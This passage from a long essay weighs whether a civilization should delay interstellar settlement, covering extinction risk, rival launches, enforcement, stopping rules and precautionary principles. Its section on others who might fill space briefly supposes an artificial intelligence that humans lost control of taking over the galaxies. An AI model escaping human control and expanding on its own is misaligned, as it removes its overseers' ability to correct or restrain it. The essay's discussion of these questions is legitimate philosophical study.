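| 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 percentage points | 80% |
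| 5 | 0 | any fall at all | anything below 100% |
| 10 | −0.5 | none | anything below 100% |

In this calculation, extinction destroys only what the launch would have been worth, so the possibility of bad futures reduces the loss from extinction just as it reduces the loss from delay. When E is below zero, extinction even counts as better than launching. But the calculation leaves out the people who would die and everything their descendants would have done at home. A civilization whose launch is a bad bet can stay where it is, and if it might later find a launch worth making, extinction also destroys that chance. With W at 10, complete learning would be worth 0.5, so each percentage point of hazard reduces the expected value by 0.005.

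Even natural dangers matter more than receding galaxies. The traditional estimate of the chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity is one in 100 million per year, which is 50 times the yearly loss to cosmic expansion. Over 10,000 years the risk adds up to about 1 in 10,000, and at equal stakes the wait would have to lower q by 4 in 100,000 to make up for it.

Human-made dangers could be far larger. A risk of 0.1 percent per century gives an H of about 10 percent over 10,000 years, and a risk of 1 percent gives 63 percent, which is more than complete learning could make up for at equal stakes. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. If the risk stayed that high for 100 centuries, humanity would have roughly a 1 in 80 million chance of surviving.

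A long wait therefore depends on the risk falling a great deal. Many people who worry about extinction expect it to fall, and call the present a "time of perils" that humanity will leave behind if it survives. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that this hypothesis is probably false, as part of a case against the claim that preventing extinction matters overwhelmingly. If the risk stays at one in six per century, humanity can expect only about five more centuries, so surviving the present one gains fairly little. The same pessimism is a strong objection to waiting for 10,000 years. But unless the ships would escape the danger, it is not a good reason to launch. If settlers took their dangerous technology with them, their civilization might not last either, and the launch would be worth less.

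A steady hazard mostly limits how long a civilization should wait. With a risk of 0.1 percent per century and equal stakes, each extra century of waiting must lower q by about 0.04 percentage points to be worthwhile. An inquiry might easily achieve this in its early centuries but fail to in later ones, so waiting 500 years could be sensible while waiting 10,000 would be reckless.

Some catastrophes would leave expansion possible. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that pandemics and nuclear wars are much more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone. The survivors might rebuild with worse values, or develop dangerous technology in a race for scarce resources. They roughly estimate that preventing such disasters does about half as much good in the long run as preventing extinction. If the same ratio held for a long wait, an H of 10 percent would require q to fall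 by 6.7 percentage points instead of 4.4.

### Rivals who will not wait

If everyone waits 10,000 years, everyone loses 2 parts in a million, but a group that waits while another expands could lose everything.

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, works out what happens when two groups from the same species compete to settle the universe. He assumes that nobody can profitably seize a settled region, because the defenders could burn up its resources rather than surrender them. If both groups have equally fast ships, the one that leaves first then gets everything it aims for.

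A late start matters less if the later ships are faster. Suppose a rival leaves at 50% of light speed, and another group follows 10,000 years later at 90%. The rival arrives first at every star within about 11,000 light years, but the followers arrive first in the rest of the Milky Way and beyond. Over longer distances, a much smaller speed advantage is enough. Sandberg calculates that on a journey of a billion light years at close to light speed, going faster by about one part in a billion makes up for leaving a year later. To make up for 10,000 years, the ships would have to go about 3 kilometres per second faster.

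A group that waits may not be able to overtake a rival that leaves first. Dust and radiation destroy ships that travel too fast, so once both groups reach the practical speed limit, neither can catch the other. The rival could also expand beyond the nearby stars. Sandberg finds that settling nearby space slowly, then using its resources to launch fast ships to distant places, is an effective strategy. With a large enough head start, even a slower group could reach regions that the others could then never get to.

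The group with the most resources can wait more safely than the others, as long as it watches its rivals. If it sees a rival launch probes, it can send its own to all the same places and use its extra energy to make them faster. If the rival's probes leave at half light speed and the stronger group's follow a year later at nine tenths, the faster probes overtake the rival's after 1.1 light years, well before the nearest star. If the stronger group takes a century to notice the launch, the rival keeps everything within about 110 light years.

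This gives a weaker group a reason to leave early and in secret, as Sandberg notes. Such a launch might be hard to spot. One of the payloads he mentions weighs 30 grams, and accelerating it to half light speed takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ joules, which a one-gigawatt power station produces in five days. A real launch would need more, because no launcher is perfectly efficient and the probe has to slow down on arrival. Nobody knows whether anything that small could copy itself.

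The contest for control of space might be decided before anyone leaves the solar system. *How to make the future better* warns that a country or company that claims unowned resources in the solar system could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority, with perhaps a billion times as much energy as before. A group that postponed interstellar launches and also left the asteroids and sunlight to others could end up unable to restrain anyone.

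### When a rival justifies launching first

Whether a group should launch to pre-empt a rival depends on how bad the rival's expansion would be. Suppose waiting would reveal everything, which makes it worth 0.5 if no rival leaves first. Suppose also that a rival who left first would take all of space.

| Value of launching now | Value of the rival's launch | Launching first is better if the chance of the rival leaving is above |
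|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.4 | −0.5 | 10% |
| −0.2 | −0.5 | 70% |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | never |

In the third row, a group expects its expansion to be worse than nothing but launches it anyway, because it thinks the likely alternative is worse still. This case is the most troubling for anyone who hopes that fear of a bad expansion will stop people from launching one. In the last row, launching first would only replace one bad bet with another.

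The reasoning is also dangerous when both sides use it. Two groups may each believe that the other has worse values, and at most one of them can be right. If each thinks the other is likely to launch, both will launch in a hurry, and the result may be worse by both groups' standards than if both had waited.

They could avoid this by dividing the reachable galaxies in advance, so that neither group loses its share by taking longer to think. If both waited, each would lose almost nothing, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. But the deal has to include everyone able to launch, and that could be many groups if launching is as easy as Armstrong and Sandberg think.

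### Others who might fill the space

If humanity dies out or never leaves Earth, something else may take the galaxies. Brauner and Grosse-Holz list three candidates: another species that evolves on Earth in the planet's remaining hundreds of millions of years, extraterrestrials, and an artificial intelligence that humans made and lost control of.

They expect all of these to be worse than human expansion, because the values we would hold after reflection probably depend partly on human culture and brains. They illustrate the implications with two people, Ana and Chris. Ana thinks human expansion would be bad on balance, so she should expect an alien expansion to be even worse, which makes human extinction less attractive to her. Chris thinks human expansion would be good. An alien expansion might be bad or merely less good, so he can't tell at once which way to revise his view. They roughly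 estimate that people like Ana should find human extinction considerably less attractive than before, and that people like Chris should think it moderately less bad.

In the launch model, let A be the expected value of what others would do with the space if humanity never used it. Extinction then loses E − A instead of E, and the fall in q needed to repay an H of 10 percent changes:

| Value of launching now | What others would do (A) | Fall in q needed |
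|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (W = 1) | nothing (0) | 4.4 percentage points |
| 0.4 (W = 1) | nearly as well as humanity (0.34) | 0.7 percentage points |
| 0.4 (W = 1) | harm (−0.4) | 8.9 percentage points |
| −0.5 (W = 10) | nothing (0) | none |
| −0.5 (W = 10) | greater harm (−1) | 0.6 percentage points |

The prospect of a bad human future makes extinction less bad only if the space humanity would have occupied stays empty, or if others would use it no worse than humanity. A pessimist who expects something worse to take humanity's place still has a reason to worry about extinction.

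The second row uses the estimate in the title of *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*. If those civilizations used the resources as well as humanity would, human extinction would lose only about a sixth of what it seems to. The essay's series gives some reasons to expect that they would, starting from the idea that humanity is probably typical. The estimate relies on the disputed assumption that we should choose as if we were also choosing for any exact copies of ourselves elsewhere.

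DiGiovanni, replying to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, is less sure that other beings would do worse than humans if they settled space instead. We have seen only one species come close to settling space. Humans have extended moral concern to strangers and to some animals, but have also committed genocides and built factory farms. Beings with entirely different values might create less of both what we think good and what we think bad.

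For people like Ana, DiGiovanni uses the same kind of test as Tomasik. If others have a 25 percent chance of settling the space, human survival is better only if their expansion would be more than four times as bad as humanity's. DiGiovanni adds that the threshold is slightly higher than this, because the others would start millions or billions of years later and could not reach as much. The correction is small for a new species on Earth, since by Ord's figures a delay of 100 million years loses only about 2 percent of the galaxies. Aliens who start a billion years from now would lose about 20 percent.

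If humanity waits and then launches, it loses much less territory to other civilizations than if it goes extinct. Suppose aliens are already spreading toward us from all sides at nearly light speed, and would meet human settlers a billion light years from here if the settlers left now. If the settlers leave 10,000 years later, the meeting point moves about 5,000 light years closer, and humanity loses 15 parts in a million of its territory. That loss is still tiny, though it is about seven times the loss to cosmic expansion.

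### Beings who already suffer

Delay would also matter if someone elsewhere needed help. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that, with more knowledge, our descendants may find that the universe is already full of things they care about. Their examples are strange: basic physical processes might turn out to have experiences, or we might live in a simulation and find a way to affect the world outside it. They put most weight on possibilities nobody has thought of yet.

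This matters most to people with suffering-focused views, who otherwise see little to gain from even a good expansion. For the person described earlier whose k is 200, a good expansion with 1 percent suffering is worth −1.01. That expansion would be better than nothing if the settlers also relieved existing suffering equal to just over half the suffering they caused.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's estimate favours expansion even on such views, but it relies on their assumption that 40 times as many resources go to shared goals as to opposed ones. DiGiovanni's ratio of 10 to 1 reverses the conclusion. He also worries that settlers who wanted to help alien creatures might help them multiply. He observes that even a one in a million chance of filling a million planets with wildlife adds, on average, as much wildlife as there is on Earth.

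Even if a civilization could rescue suffering creatures on distant planets, it would have little reason to hurry. If the creatures would otherwise suffer for another billion years, leaving 10,000 years late lets one part in 100,000 of that suffering continue. That would be terrible for them, but settlers who leave with mistaken ideas about what helps could make the rest worse. The civilization could first use telescopes, and probes that cannot copy themselves, to find out whether there is anyone to rescue.

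### Making everyone wait

Someone has to make sure that nobody launches a mission to expand into space during the wait. If a 30-gram payload could really be enough, this would require close and lasting surveillance of everyone with a powerful laser or accelerator.

*What to do in a vulnerable universe* (JordanStone, 2026) compares ways to police a galaxy, and the same choices would arise before any launch. One option is a single enforcer, with a legal limit on how much energy or matter anyone else may own. The limit would leave the enforcer strong enough to stop any offender, but its values could drift, or someone could corrupt it. JordanStone also worries that such a powerful enforcer would be at odds with free will. Without an enforcer, the groups could agree to act together against anyone who broke the limit, but a few of them could pool their resources and ignore it. A gentler option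 is to build monitoring equipment into everyone's infrastructure. It would look only for forbidden projects and delete everything else it recorded.

An enforcer that turned permanently authoritarian could do far more damage than the delay. In Forethought's example, a strong world government makes all future civilization 5 percent less valuable. That loss is 25,000 times as large as the loss from galaxies receding out of reach during a 10,000-year wait.

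It would be worse if the enforcer adopted cruel values and then launched. At equal stakes, waiting with complete learning is worth 0.5 and launching now is worth 0.4, so waiting becomes the worse choice if the enforcer has more than about a 7 percent chance of becoming a tyrant that launches a bad expansion. Each percentage point of that chance lowers the value of waiting by 0.015 when W is 1 and by 0.105 when W is 10. Larger possible harms therefore make extinction less of a concern and a corrupt enforcer more of one. A permanent ban on launching would not avoid this danger, because it would need an enforcer for even longer.

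A single authority also makes the whole outcome depend on one set of values. If a thousand groups each settled a thousandth of space and succeeded or failed independently, the total value would almost certainly be close to the average of 0.4. Someone who maximizes expected value would consider this no better than one group settling all of space. But under Buchak's rule with a caution of 2, the single group's launch is worth 0.06, while the thousand separate launches are worth about 0.39. So a cautious person has a reason to prefer many independent groups, as long as one group's failure cannot ruin the others.

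### Dangers that multiply with settlement

JordanStone thinks vacuum decay is only one of the dangers that might destroy a galactic civilization. The 2026 essay lists three others among the most worrying: self-replicating spacecraft that attack every civilization they find, faster-than-light travel that allows attacks nobody can see coming, and ideas so harmful and contagious that they bring down any society that learns of them. JordanStone guesses that at least half of all such dangers are still undiscovered. The essay's estimate of the chance that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilization varies from day to day, between 20 and 70 percent.

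These are guesses about physics that nobody understands yet, and faster-than-light travel may well be impossible. But they mean that launching has a hazard of its own. Suppose a launch without any common rules has a 45 percent chance, the middle of the range, of ending in an early disaster of this kind. Such disasters would end bad expansions as well as good ones, so if they wipe out nearly all the value and harm alike, E falls from 0.4 to 0.22. A civilization that used a wait to solve this problem, and learned nothing else, would come out ahead as long as its own excess hazard was below 45 percent. If it spent the wait on moral philosophy instead, the danger would be the same whenever it launched.

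According to JordanStone, the danger requires actors that are numerous, powerful and independent, so removing any one of these conditions would reduce it. A civilization could limit what each settlement owns, send machines that only gather energy, or keep people in virtual worlds where they cannot affect anything outside. It could also send the same artificial intelligence to every star, so that all settlements behave alike. But this would copy any error in the civilization's values exactly to every settlement, so it is safe only if those values are already right.

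Advanced civilizations might also reach the same moral views independently, and few would then risk destroying a galaxy. JordanStone considers this one of the strongest reasons to be less alarmed. Aliens, if they exist, would be a reason for more alarm, because they could set off a disaster whatever humanity did. A civilization that stayed small would then have no say in managing the danger, and JordanStone accepts that this could favour expanding quickly.

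JordanStone credits Ord with observing that settling more places makes a civilization safer at first but eventually makes it less safe. Suppose that, each century, every settled star system has a 1 in 100 chance of destroying itself and a 1 in a billion chance of destroying everyone, and that survivors can resettle any system that destroys itself.

| Settled systems | Chance per century that the whole civilization ends |
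|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 200 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 63% |

With these numbers, a civilization is safest in five systems. Staying in one leaves it exposed to local disasters, and spreading to a billion makes a galaxy-wide disaster likely within a century or two. A few settlements with a limit on how much their machines could copy themselves would remove nearly all the hazard of waiting at home, and would not count as a launch. But the settlers would have to keep to the limit for thousands of years, light years away from anyone who could enforce it.

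## Whether waiting is close to dominant

Waiting can go wrong through extinction, rivals or a corrupt enforcer. It might still be close to dominant, meaning almost as good as launching in every case and far better in some. Whether it is depends on what kind of dominance we mean.

One option dominates another case by case if it does at least as well however things turn out, and better in at least one case. Stochastic dominance is easier to satisfy. The option needs at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, explains the difference with two tickets for a coin toss. One pays $1 on heads and the other pays $2 on tails. The tails ticket stochastically dominates the heads ticket, because both give a 50 percent chance of at least $1 and only the tails ticket gives any chance of $2. It doesn't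 dominate case by case, because it pays nothing on heads.

Hardly anyone thinks it is rational to choose a stochastically dominated option. Expected utility theory and Buchak's rule both forbid it. If waiting stochastically dominated launching, people who ranked the outcomes in the same order should all prefer to wait, even if they disagreed about how cautious to be or how large the harm might be.

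An option that fails both tests can still be a safe choice if it has a small worst-case regret, which is the most one could lose by choosing it when another option was better.

### Four ways a wait could turn out

The table compares launching now with waiting 10,000 years, which loses a fraction d, or 2 parts in a million. It leaves out extinction and rivals.

| Case | Launch now | Wait, then launch | What waiting does |
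|---|---|---|---|
| Present values are good and stay good | B | (1 − d)B | Loses 2 parts in a million of B |
| Present values are bad and the wait corrects them | −W | (1 − d)B | Gains almost B + W |
| Present values are bad and the wait doesn't correct them | −W | −(1 − d)W | Delays the harm and reduces it by 2 parts in a million |
| Present values are good and the wait corrupts them | B | −(1 − d)W | Loses almost B + W |

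Neither waiting nor launching dominates case by case. Waiting does slightly worse than launching when good values stay good and much worse when good values become corrupt.

Launching and waiting have nearly the same worst-case regret. Someone could lose almost B + W by launching when the wait would have corrected their values, or by waiting when it corrupts them. The two regrets are equal when W equals B. When W is 10 times B, waiting has the smaller regret, but only by 18 millionths of B.

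If corruption and extinction were impossible, the most a civilization could lose by waiting would be 2 millionths of B. At equal stakes, it could lose a million times as much by launching. Waiting would then be very close to dominant. The claim that waiting is close to dominant therefore depends on corruption and the excess hazard (H) both being small.

### Correction and corruption

Let m be the chance that a wait turns a bad expansion into a good one, and n the chance that it turns a good one into a bad one. Ignoring the tiny loss d, waiting is worth

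(1 − H)(E + (m − n)(B + W))

The same stakes, B + W, multiply both the probability of correcting bad values and the probability of corrupting good ones. A larger W makes correction more important but also makes corruption worse, so it favours waiting only if correction is more likely than corruption. Whether reflection improves values more often than it corrupts them is an empirical question that we can't settle with decision theory.

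If the premise is true, m needs to exceed n by only a very small margin for waiting to be better. The usual launch has a 50 percent chance of a good expansion and a 10 percent chance of an equally large harm. In that case, with no excess hazard, waiting 10,000 years is better if m exceeds n by 4 in 10 million. With a hazard of 10 percent, m must exceed n by 2.2 percentage points.

But good launches are five times as common as bad ones in this example, so a small rate of corruption can cancel a much larger rate of correction. If waiting corrected one bad launch in five, it would gain 2 percentage points, but corrupting one good launch in 25 would cancel that gain.

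Suppose the wait corrects 2 percentage points and corrupts 1, so the chance of a good expansion rises from 50 to 51 percent and the chance of a bad one falls from 10 to 9 percent. Waiting then gives a better chance of avoiding harm and of getting at least 99.9998 percent of B. It still doesn't stochastically dominate launching now, because launching now has a 50 percent chance of getting all of B and waiting has no chance of getting all of it.

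Tarsney's main result removes even this gap for someone who cares about the total value in the universe. Such a person doesn't know how much value exists in places nobody here can affect, which makes the total that would follow from either choice more uncertain. Tarsney proves that, with enough of this background uncertainty, an option with a higher expected value stochastically dominates the alternative. The proof requires that the value at stake simply adds to the value elsewhere, and that the probabilities of extreme background totals do not fall off too fast.

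In this example, very little background uncertainty is enough to make waiting dominant. If the background follows a double-exponential curve, the simplest one that meets Tarsney's condition, its scale needs to be only about a ten-thousandth of B. Tarsney concedes that it seems implausible at first that galaxies nobody can affect could settle the choice. Rejecting that idea changes little here, because without background uncertainty waiting falls short of dominance by only the 2 parts in a million.

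Excess hazard is a bigger obstacle. If the chance of dying out during the wait is above about 2 percent, waiting is less likely to lead to a good expansion than launching now, which has a 50 percent chance. Waiting still has the higher expected value until the hazard reaches 4.8 percent, but between 2 and 4.8 percent, a person needs either much more background uncertainty or some view about how good and bad outcomes compare to favor waiting.

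### When to stop

If a 10,000-year wait is worthwhile today, people 10,000 years from now can make the same argument, because waiting another 10,000 years will also lose only 2 parts in a million of what remains. If every generation reasons this way, nobody ever leaves.

*The nutshell kings* (2022), a defence of space settlement, objects to people who want to solve all the problems on Earth first, since there will always be some. It accepts that some delay may be reasonable, but not a delay until the Sun becomes a red giant. It also compares arguments for delaying settlement to arguments for delaying action on climate change. The comparison is unfair about the harm from delay, because greenhouse gases build up in the meantime, whereas leaving a year later loses one part in 5 billion. But in both debates, someone who would rather not act can always find another reason to postpone.

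In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a series of trades that each look excellent but together end badly. You are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by another 0.1 percent of its current value. After 50,000 trades, your ticket promises an unimaginably long life but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night. A civilization that keeps risking extinction for a slightly better launch could end up in a similar position.

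Bernanke's rule for investors would prevent this, because it tells the civilization to stop waiting once another year's expected gain falls below its expected loss. Suppose study can reduce the chance of a bad expansion from 10 percent to 1 percent, and the part still to be removed halves every 500 years. Suppose also that avoided disasters become worthless expansions, not good ones. These figures are invented, but they show how strongly the best length of wait depends on the danger at home:

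| Added risk of extinction while waiting | Best wait if W = 1 | Best wait if W = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,100 years | 11,900 years |
| 1 in a million per century, as for asteroids | 7,300 years | 9,100 years |
| 0.1% per century | 2,300 years | 4,100 years |
| 1% per century | 700 years | 2,500 years |
| 1 in 6 per century | Launch at once | 1,000 years |

A harm ten times as large adds only about 1,800 years to the wait in most rows, because each 500 years of study finds half as much as the previous 500. In the bottom right corner of the table, the civilization has only about a 16 percent chance of surviving until its launch, but it still waits because launching at once would be worse than nothing.

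A risk of corruption shortens the best wait further. Corruption turns a good launch into a bad one, which loses B + W, whereas extinction leaves nothing and loses only B. One percentage point of corruption among good launches therefore matters twice as much as one percentage point of extinction when W equals B, and 11 times as much when W is 10 times B.

The rule only determines when to stop studying, and launching may still be a bad bet at that point. It is also hard to apply, because nobody knows in advance how fast moral inquiry will progress. People who enjoy the inquiry, or hold power because of it, may always expect the next century to be unusually productive. They could look at how much the previous century changed the plan for the launch. This would miss a late breakthrough, but it would stop them from continuing to study forever in the hope of one.

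### A tiny chance of enormous harm

If W is large enough, a minuscule chance of it can outweigh everything else. Forethought illustrates this with a "Common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives and are free to do almost anything harmless. Suppose no future could be much better than this, while harm keeps growing with the number of victims. About 10²² star systems are within reach. If someone optimized all of them for misery, the result would be more than 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. Human survival would then be bad in expectation if the chance of this were more than one in 10²².

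No study of ethics could reduce the risk of a disaster to one in 10²², so under these assumptions no launch would ever be worthwhile. But waiting might not be safe either, because a tyrant could take over in the meantime and launch to cause harm, and the chance of that may also be more than one in 10²². When the possible harm is this large, the best plan is the one with the smallest chance of it, and people would have to compare chances far too small to estimate.

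Each way of keeping such tiny chances from deciding the matter has a drawback. Beckstead and Thomas show that anyone who ranks risky options consistently must either let tiny chances of enormous stakes outweigh a certainty, which they call recklessness, or sometimes reject a tiny change in probability no matter how much the stakes improve, which they call timidity. The only alternative is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

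One timid approach puts a limit on how bad an outcome can be. Suppose misery in a few galaxies is close to that limit. A civilization facing a 1 percent chance of misery in billions of galaxies might then refuse to limit the possible disaster to a few galaxies if doing so raised its probability to 1.001 percent. How bad a new disaster would be would also depend on how much misery already exists in places nobody can reach. Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on badness especially hard to believe, because additional years of bad life do not seem to become less bad as they add up.

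Another approach is to ignore very improbable outcomes. Taken literally, this would mean ignoring every outcome, since each exact way an expansion could go is extremely improbable. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring only the most extreme outcomes at either end of the range, except to break ties. But much then depends on where the cut-off is. If it were one in a billion, a slightly lower chance of misery in every reachable galaxy would matter less than a slightly higher chance of a single toothache.

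Accepting recklessness creates a problem for dominance. A launch might have a 1 in 2 chance of doing 2 units of harm, a 1 in 4 chance of doing 4, a 1 in 8 chance of doing 8, and so on without end. Its expected harm is infinite, but any harm it actually did would be finite, so recklessness implies that the launch is worse than every one of its possible outcomes. Reckless people who think a harm could be infinite must also let the slightest chance of it outweigh every finite good.

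Tarsney's solution is to forbid only stochastically dominated options. Suppose a launch has an 80 percent chance of being worth 1 unit and a 1 in 100 billion chance of doing a trillion units of harm. Its expected value is −9.2, so an expected-value maximizer would stay at home. Staying at home stochastically dominates launching only if the background uncertainty is at least about 80 billion times as large as B. Below that level, people may do either. Tarsney's rule keeps tiny chances from determining the decision, but many people will think a theory that permits such a launch is too lenient.

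This problem does not arise in the earlier example, where waiting corrected 2 percentage points and corrupted 1. The case for waiting there rests on ordinary probabilities, so it is the same whichever of these drawbacks one prefers to accept.

### Peppiatt's precautionary rule

The most detailed rule for when to launch comes from *The Case Against the Stars*, a 2026 book that Peppiatt wrote during a research internship at the Center for Reducing Suffering. Peppiatt argues that one ought not to do something now if it meets four conditions:

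- It is effectively irreversible.
- It carries a non-negligible risk of catastrophic harm.
- Nobody can reliably prevent that harm under present conditions.
- One can postpone it without giving up comparable benefits.

Peppiatt thinks irreversible colonization meets all four, and concludes that we should not begin it until someone has demonstrated robust constraints on the suffering it could cause. The rule covers sending microbes to other stars, launching von Neumann probes, founding independent colonies that can expand further, and creating vast biological or digital populations. It does not rule out settlement inside the solar system, which Peppiatt considers easier to govern.

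Much of the book argues that the risks are real. It discusses animals, human colonists and artificial minds in turn, estimates how much suffering each danger could involve, and disputes the hope that settlers would reliably help alien creatures. Peppiatt ends with the precautionary argument, which is meant to persuade even readers who accept nearly all the pro-colonization assumptions.

The condition about postponement is well supported if the only loss from waiting is the galaxies that recede out of reach. It fails if a rival is about to leave, or if the civilization is likely to die out before it launches. In either case, Peppiatt's argument no longer rules out a launch, although launching may still be a bad bet.

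Peppiatt calls a risk non-negligible if we can be confident that its probability is above zero, even if we cannot estimate how bad the harm would be. This definition doesn't require an estimate of W, but it counts any probability above zero, however small. If "constraints" had to remove every such risk, no civilization could ever launch. If they only had to make the launch a good bet, the chance of a bad expansion would need to be below 5 percent when W is 10, and below 0.5 percent when W is 100. The argument for waiting now is the same on either reading, but the length of the wait could differ by thousands of years.

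The same four conditions could also rule out some ways of enforcing the wait. A world authority powerful enough to stop every launch might be impossible to remove, might become a cruel tyranny, and might have no reliable safeguard against that. If nobody can launch yet, people can also postpone creating such an authority. Anyone who accepts Peppiatt's principle should therefore prefer weaker or temporary restrictions for as long as they work.

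The exception for the solar system also needs care, because Forethought's example of a hellish future uses only one solar system's resources. Peppiatt's rule would forbid the vast populations in that example but would allow a settlement that gathers enough power to launch later without permission.

### Deep Reflection

Bentham's Bulldog makes a more optimistic case for waiting in *For A Deep Reflection* (2026). The essay adopts Ord's idea of a long reflection, but without people sitting in armchairs for 1,000 years while progress stops. It argues that with help from advanced AI, a few years of reflection might achieve more than humans could in a millennium.

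If that is right, the hazard matters much less. A five-year wait loses one billionth of the galaxies. Even if the risk of extinction were one in six per century and launching would avoid it entirely, waiting five years would add a risk of only about 0.9 percent. At equal stakes, correction would need to be about 0.2 percentage points more likely than corruption to justify the wait.

The essay's main evidence is historical. If people had settled space a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and sixty years ago they might have taken segregation. Today they might take factory farming. This suggests that each generation should expect to hold some terrible moral views without noticing, and that waiting can help, since many societies abandoned slavery and segregation. But new wrongs can spread in the meantime, as DiGiovanni's example of factory farming shows.

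Mistaken values could make expansion worse than nothing even if nobody suffered. The essay contrasts totalism, which adds up everyone's welfare, with critical-level views, which count a life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some threshold. Suppose settlers who believe in totalism create enormous numbers of barely happy people, each with a welfare of 1. If the right theory is a critical-level view with a threshold of 2, each person makes the universe worse by 1.

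Bentham's Bulldog also argues that anyone who doubts the benefits of reflection should want people to reflect less before big decisions, since the present amount is unlikely to be exactly right. This works against someone who thinks the present amount is ideal, but it doesn't show that more is better. It also concerns the quality of decisions, not whether the people who end up making them will care about getting them right. Forethought points out that a dictator could learn what is morally valuable and ignore it, or avoid learning it so as not to change.

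A reader replying to the essay objects that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people test them against the world. If each step had a 1 percent chance of error, a chain of 100 steps would have a 63 percent chance of containing at least one error. The reader concludes that moral reflection should happen alongside expansion and not delay it by much. That would be reasonable for a few settlements with working limits on further growth, which could serve as experiments, but not for a launch that nobody can call back, because people would discover a mistake only after it had started to spread.

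### Dates, renewals and maxipok

Some rules for ending the wait set a time instead of a condition. According to The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*, Deudney would lift his ban on space settlement only after several centuries, if at all, to give people time to improve their habits. But that time could pass without their habits improving.

*How to make the future better* suggests that major laws should expire unless people renew them, perhaps every 20 years. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to lapse after 19 years. A law could also expire after a certain amount of computation, which would make sense if machines did most of the thinking. MacAskill also suggests allowing travel beyond the solar system only by international agreement, or only for verified scientific purposes. Restrictions could also start automatically, for example once the space economy became 1 percent as large as Earth's.

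Expiry dates make a permanent mistake less likely, but they suit short waits better than long ones. A 10,000-year ban with 20-year terms would need about 500 renewals. If each renewal had a 99.9 percent chance of passing, the ban would have about a 61 percent chance of lasting the full period, and at 99 percent it would have less than a 1 percent chance. A civilization could reduce the risk from an early lapse by requiring new approval for each launch even after the ban expires.

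Following maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximizing the chance of an OK outcome, can mean rejecting a wait that would greatly raise expected value. Suppose W is 10 and waiting would make every bad expansion worthless instead, but carry a 1 percent chance of extinction. Waiting raises the expected value from −0.5 to 0.495. But it lowers the chance of a good future from 50 to 49.5 percent, so under maxipok we should launch now. A commenter on MacAskill and Assadi's shorter article defends a broader use of maxipok, arguing that most ways of permanently locking in bad values would lose over 90 percent of the future's value and so count as existential catastrophes. More bad futures then count as catastrophes, but the rule still doesn't rank hellish ones below an empty universe.

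Forethought proposes replacing maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. The decision whether to launch easily qualifies, because at equal stakes, learning exactly how an expansion would turn out raises its expected value by a quarter. A 10,000-year delay alone changes the expected value by only 2 parts in a million, 1/500 of the threshold. By this standard, what people do during the wait deserves far more attention than how long it lasts. Forethought also suggests a temporary ban on settling space or acquiring resources there, and more moral discussion before anyone makes permanent decisions.

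The rules meet different conditions:

| Rule | What would end the wait | Ranks a harmful expansion below none | Allows for extinction during the wait | Guards against corrupted values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peppiatt's precaution | Demonstrated limits on suffering | Yes | Only if it makes postponement costly | Only if the limits bind later generations |
| Deep Reflection | Enough reflection, with no set test | Yes | Yes, by keeping the wait short | No, it expects reflection to help |
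| Laws that expire | A date, unless people renew | Depends on who votes | Partly, through regular reviews | Partly, since people can drop a bad law |
| Maxipok | No further rise in the chance of an OK outcome | No | Yes | Yes, though it ranks corruption no lower than extinction |
| Grand challenges | No set end | Yes | Yes | Yes, by improving institutions as well as values |

The table leaves out Tomasik's advice to make expansion safer without opposing it, because that advice does not require anyone to wait. Following it could still make a bad expansion less likely if a wait proved impossible to enforce.
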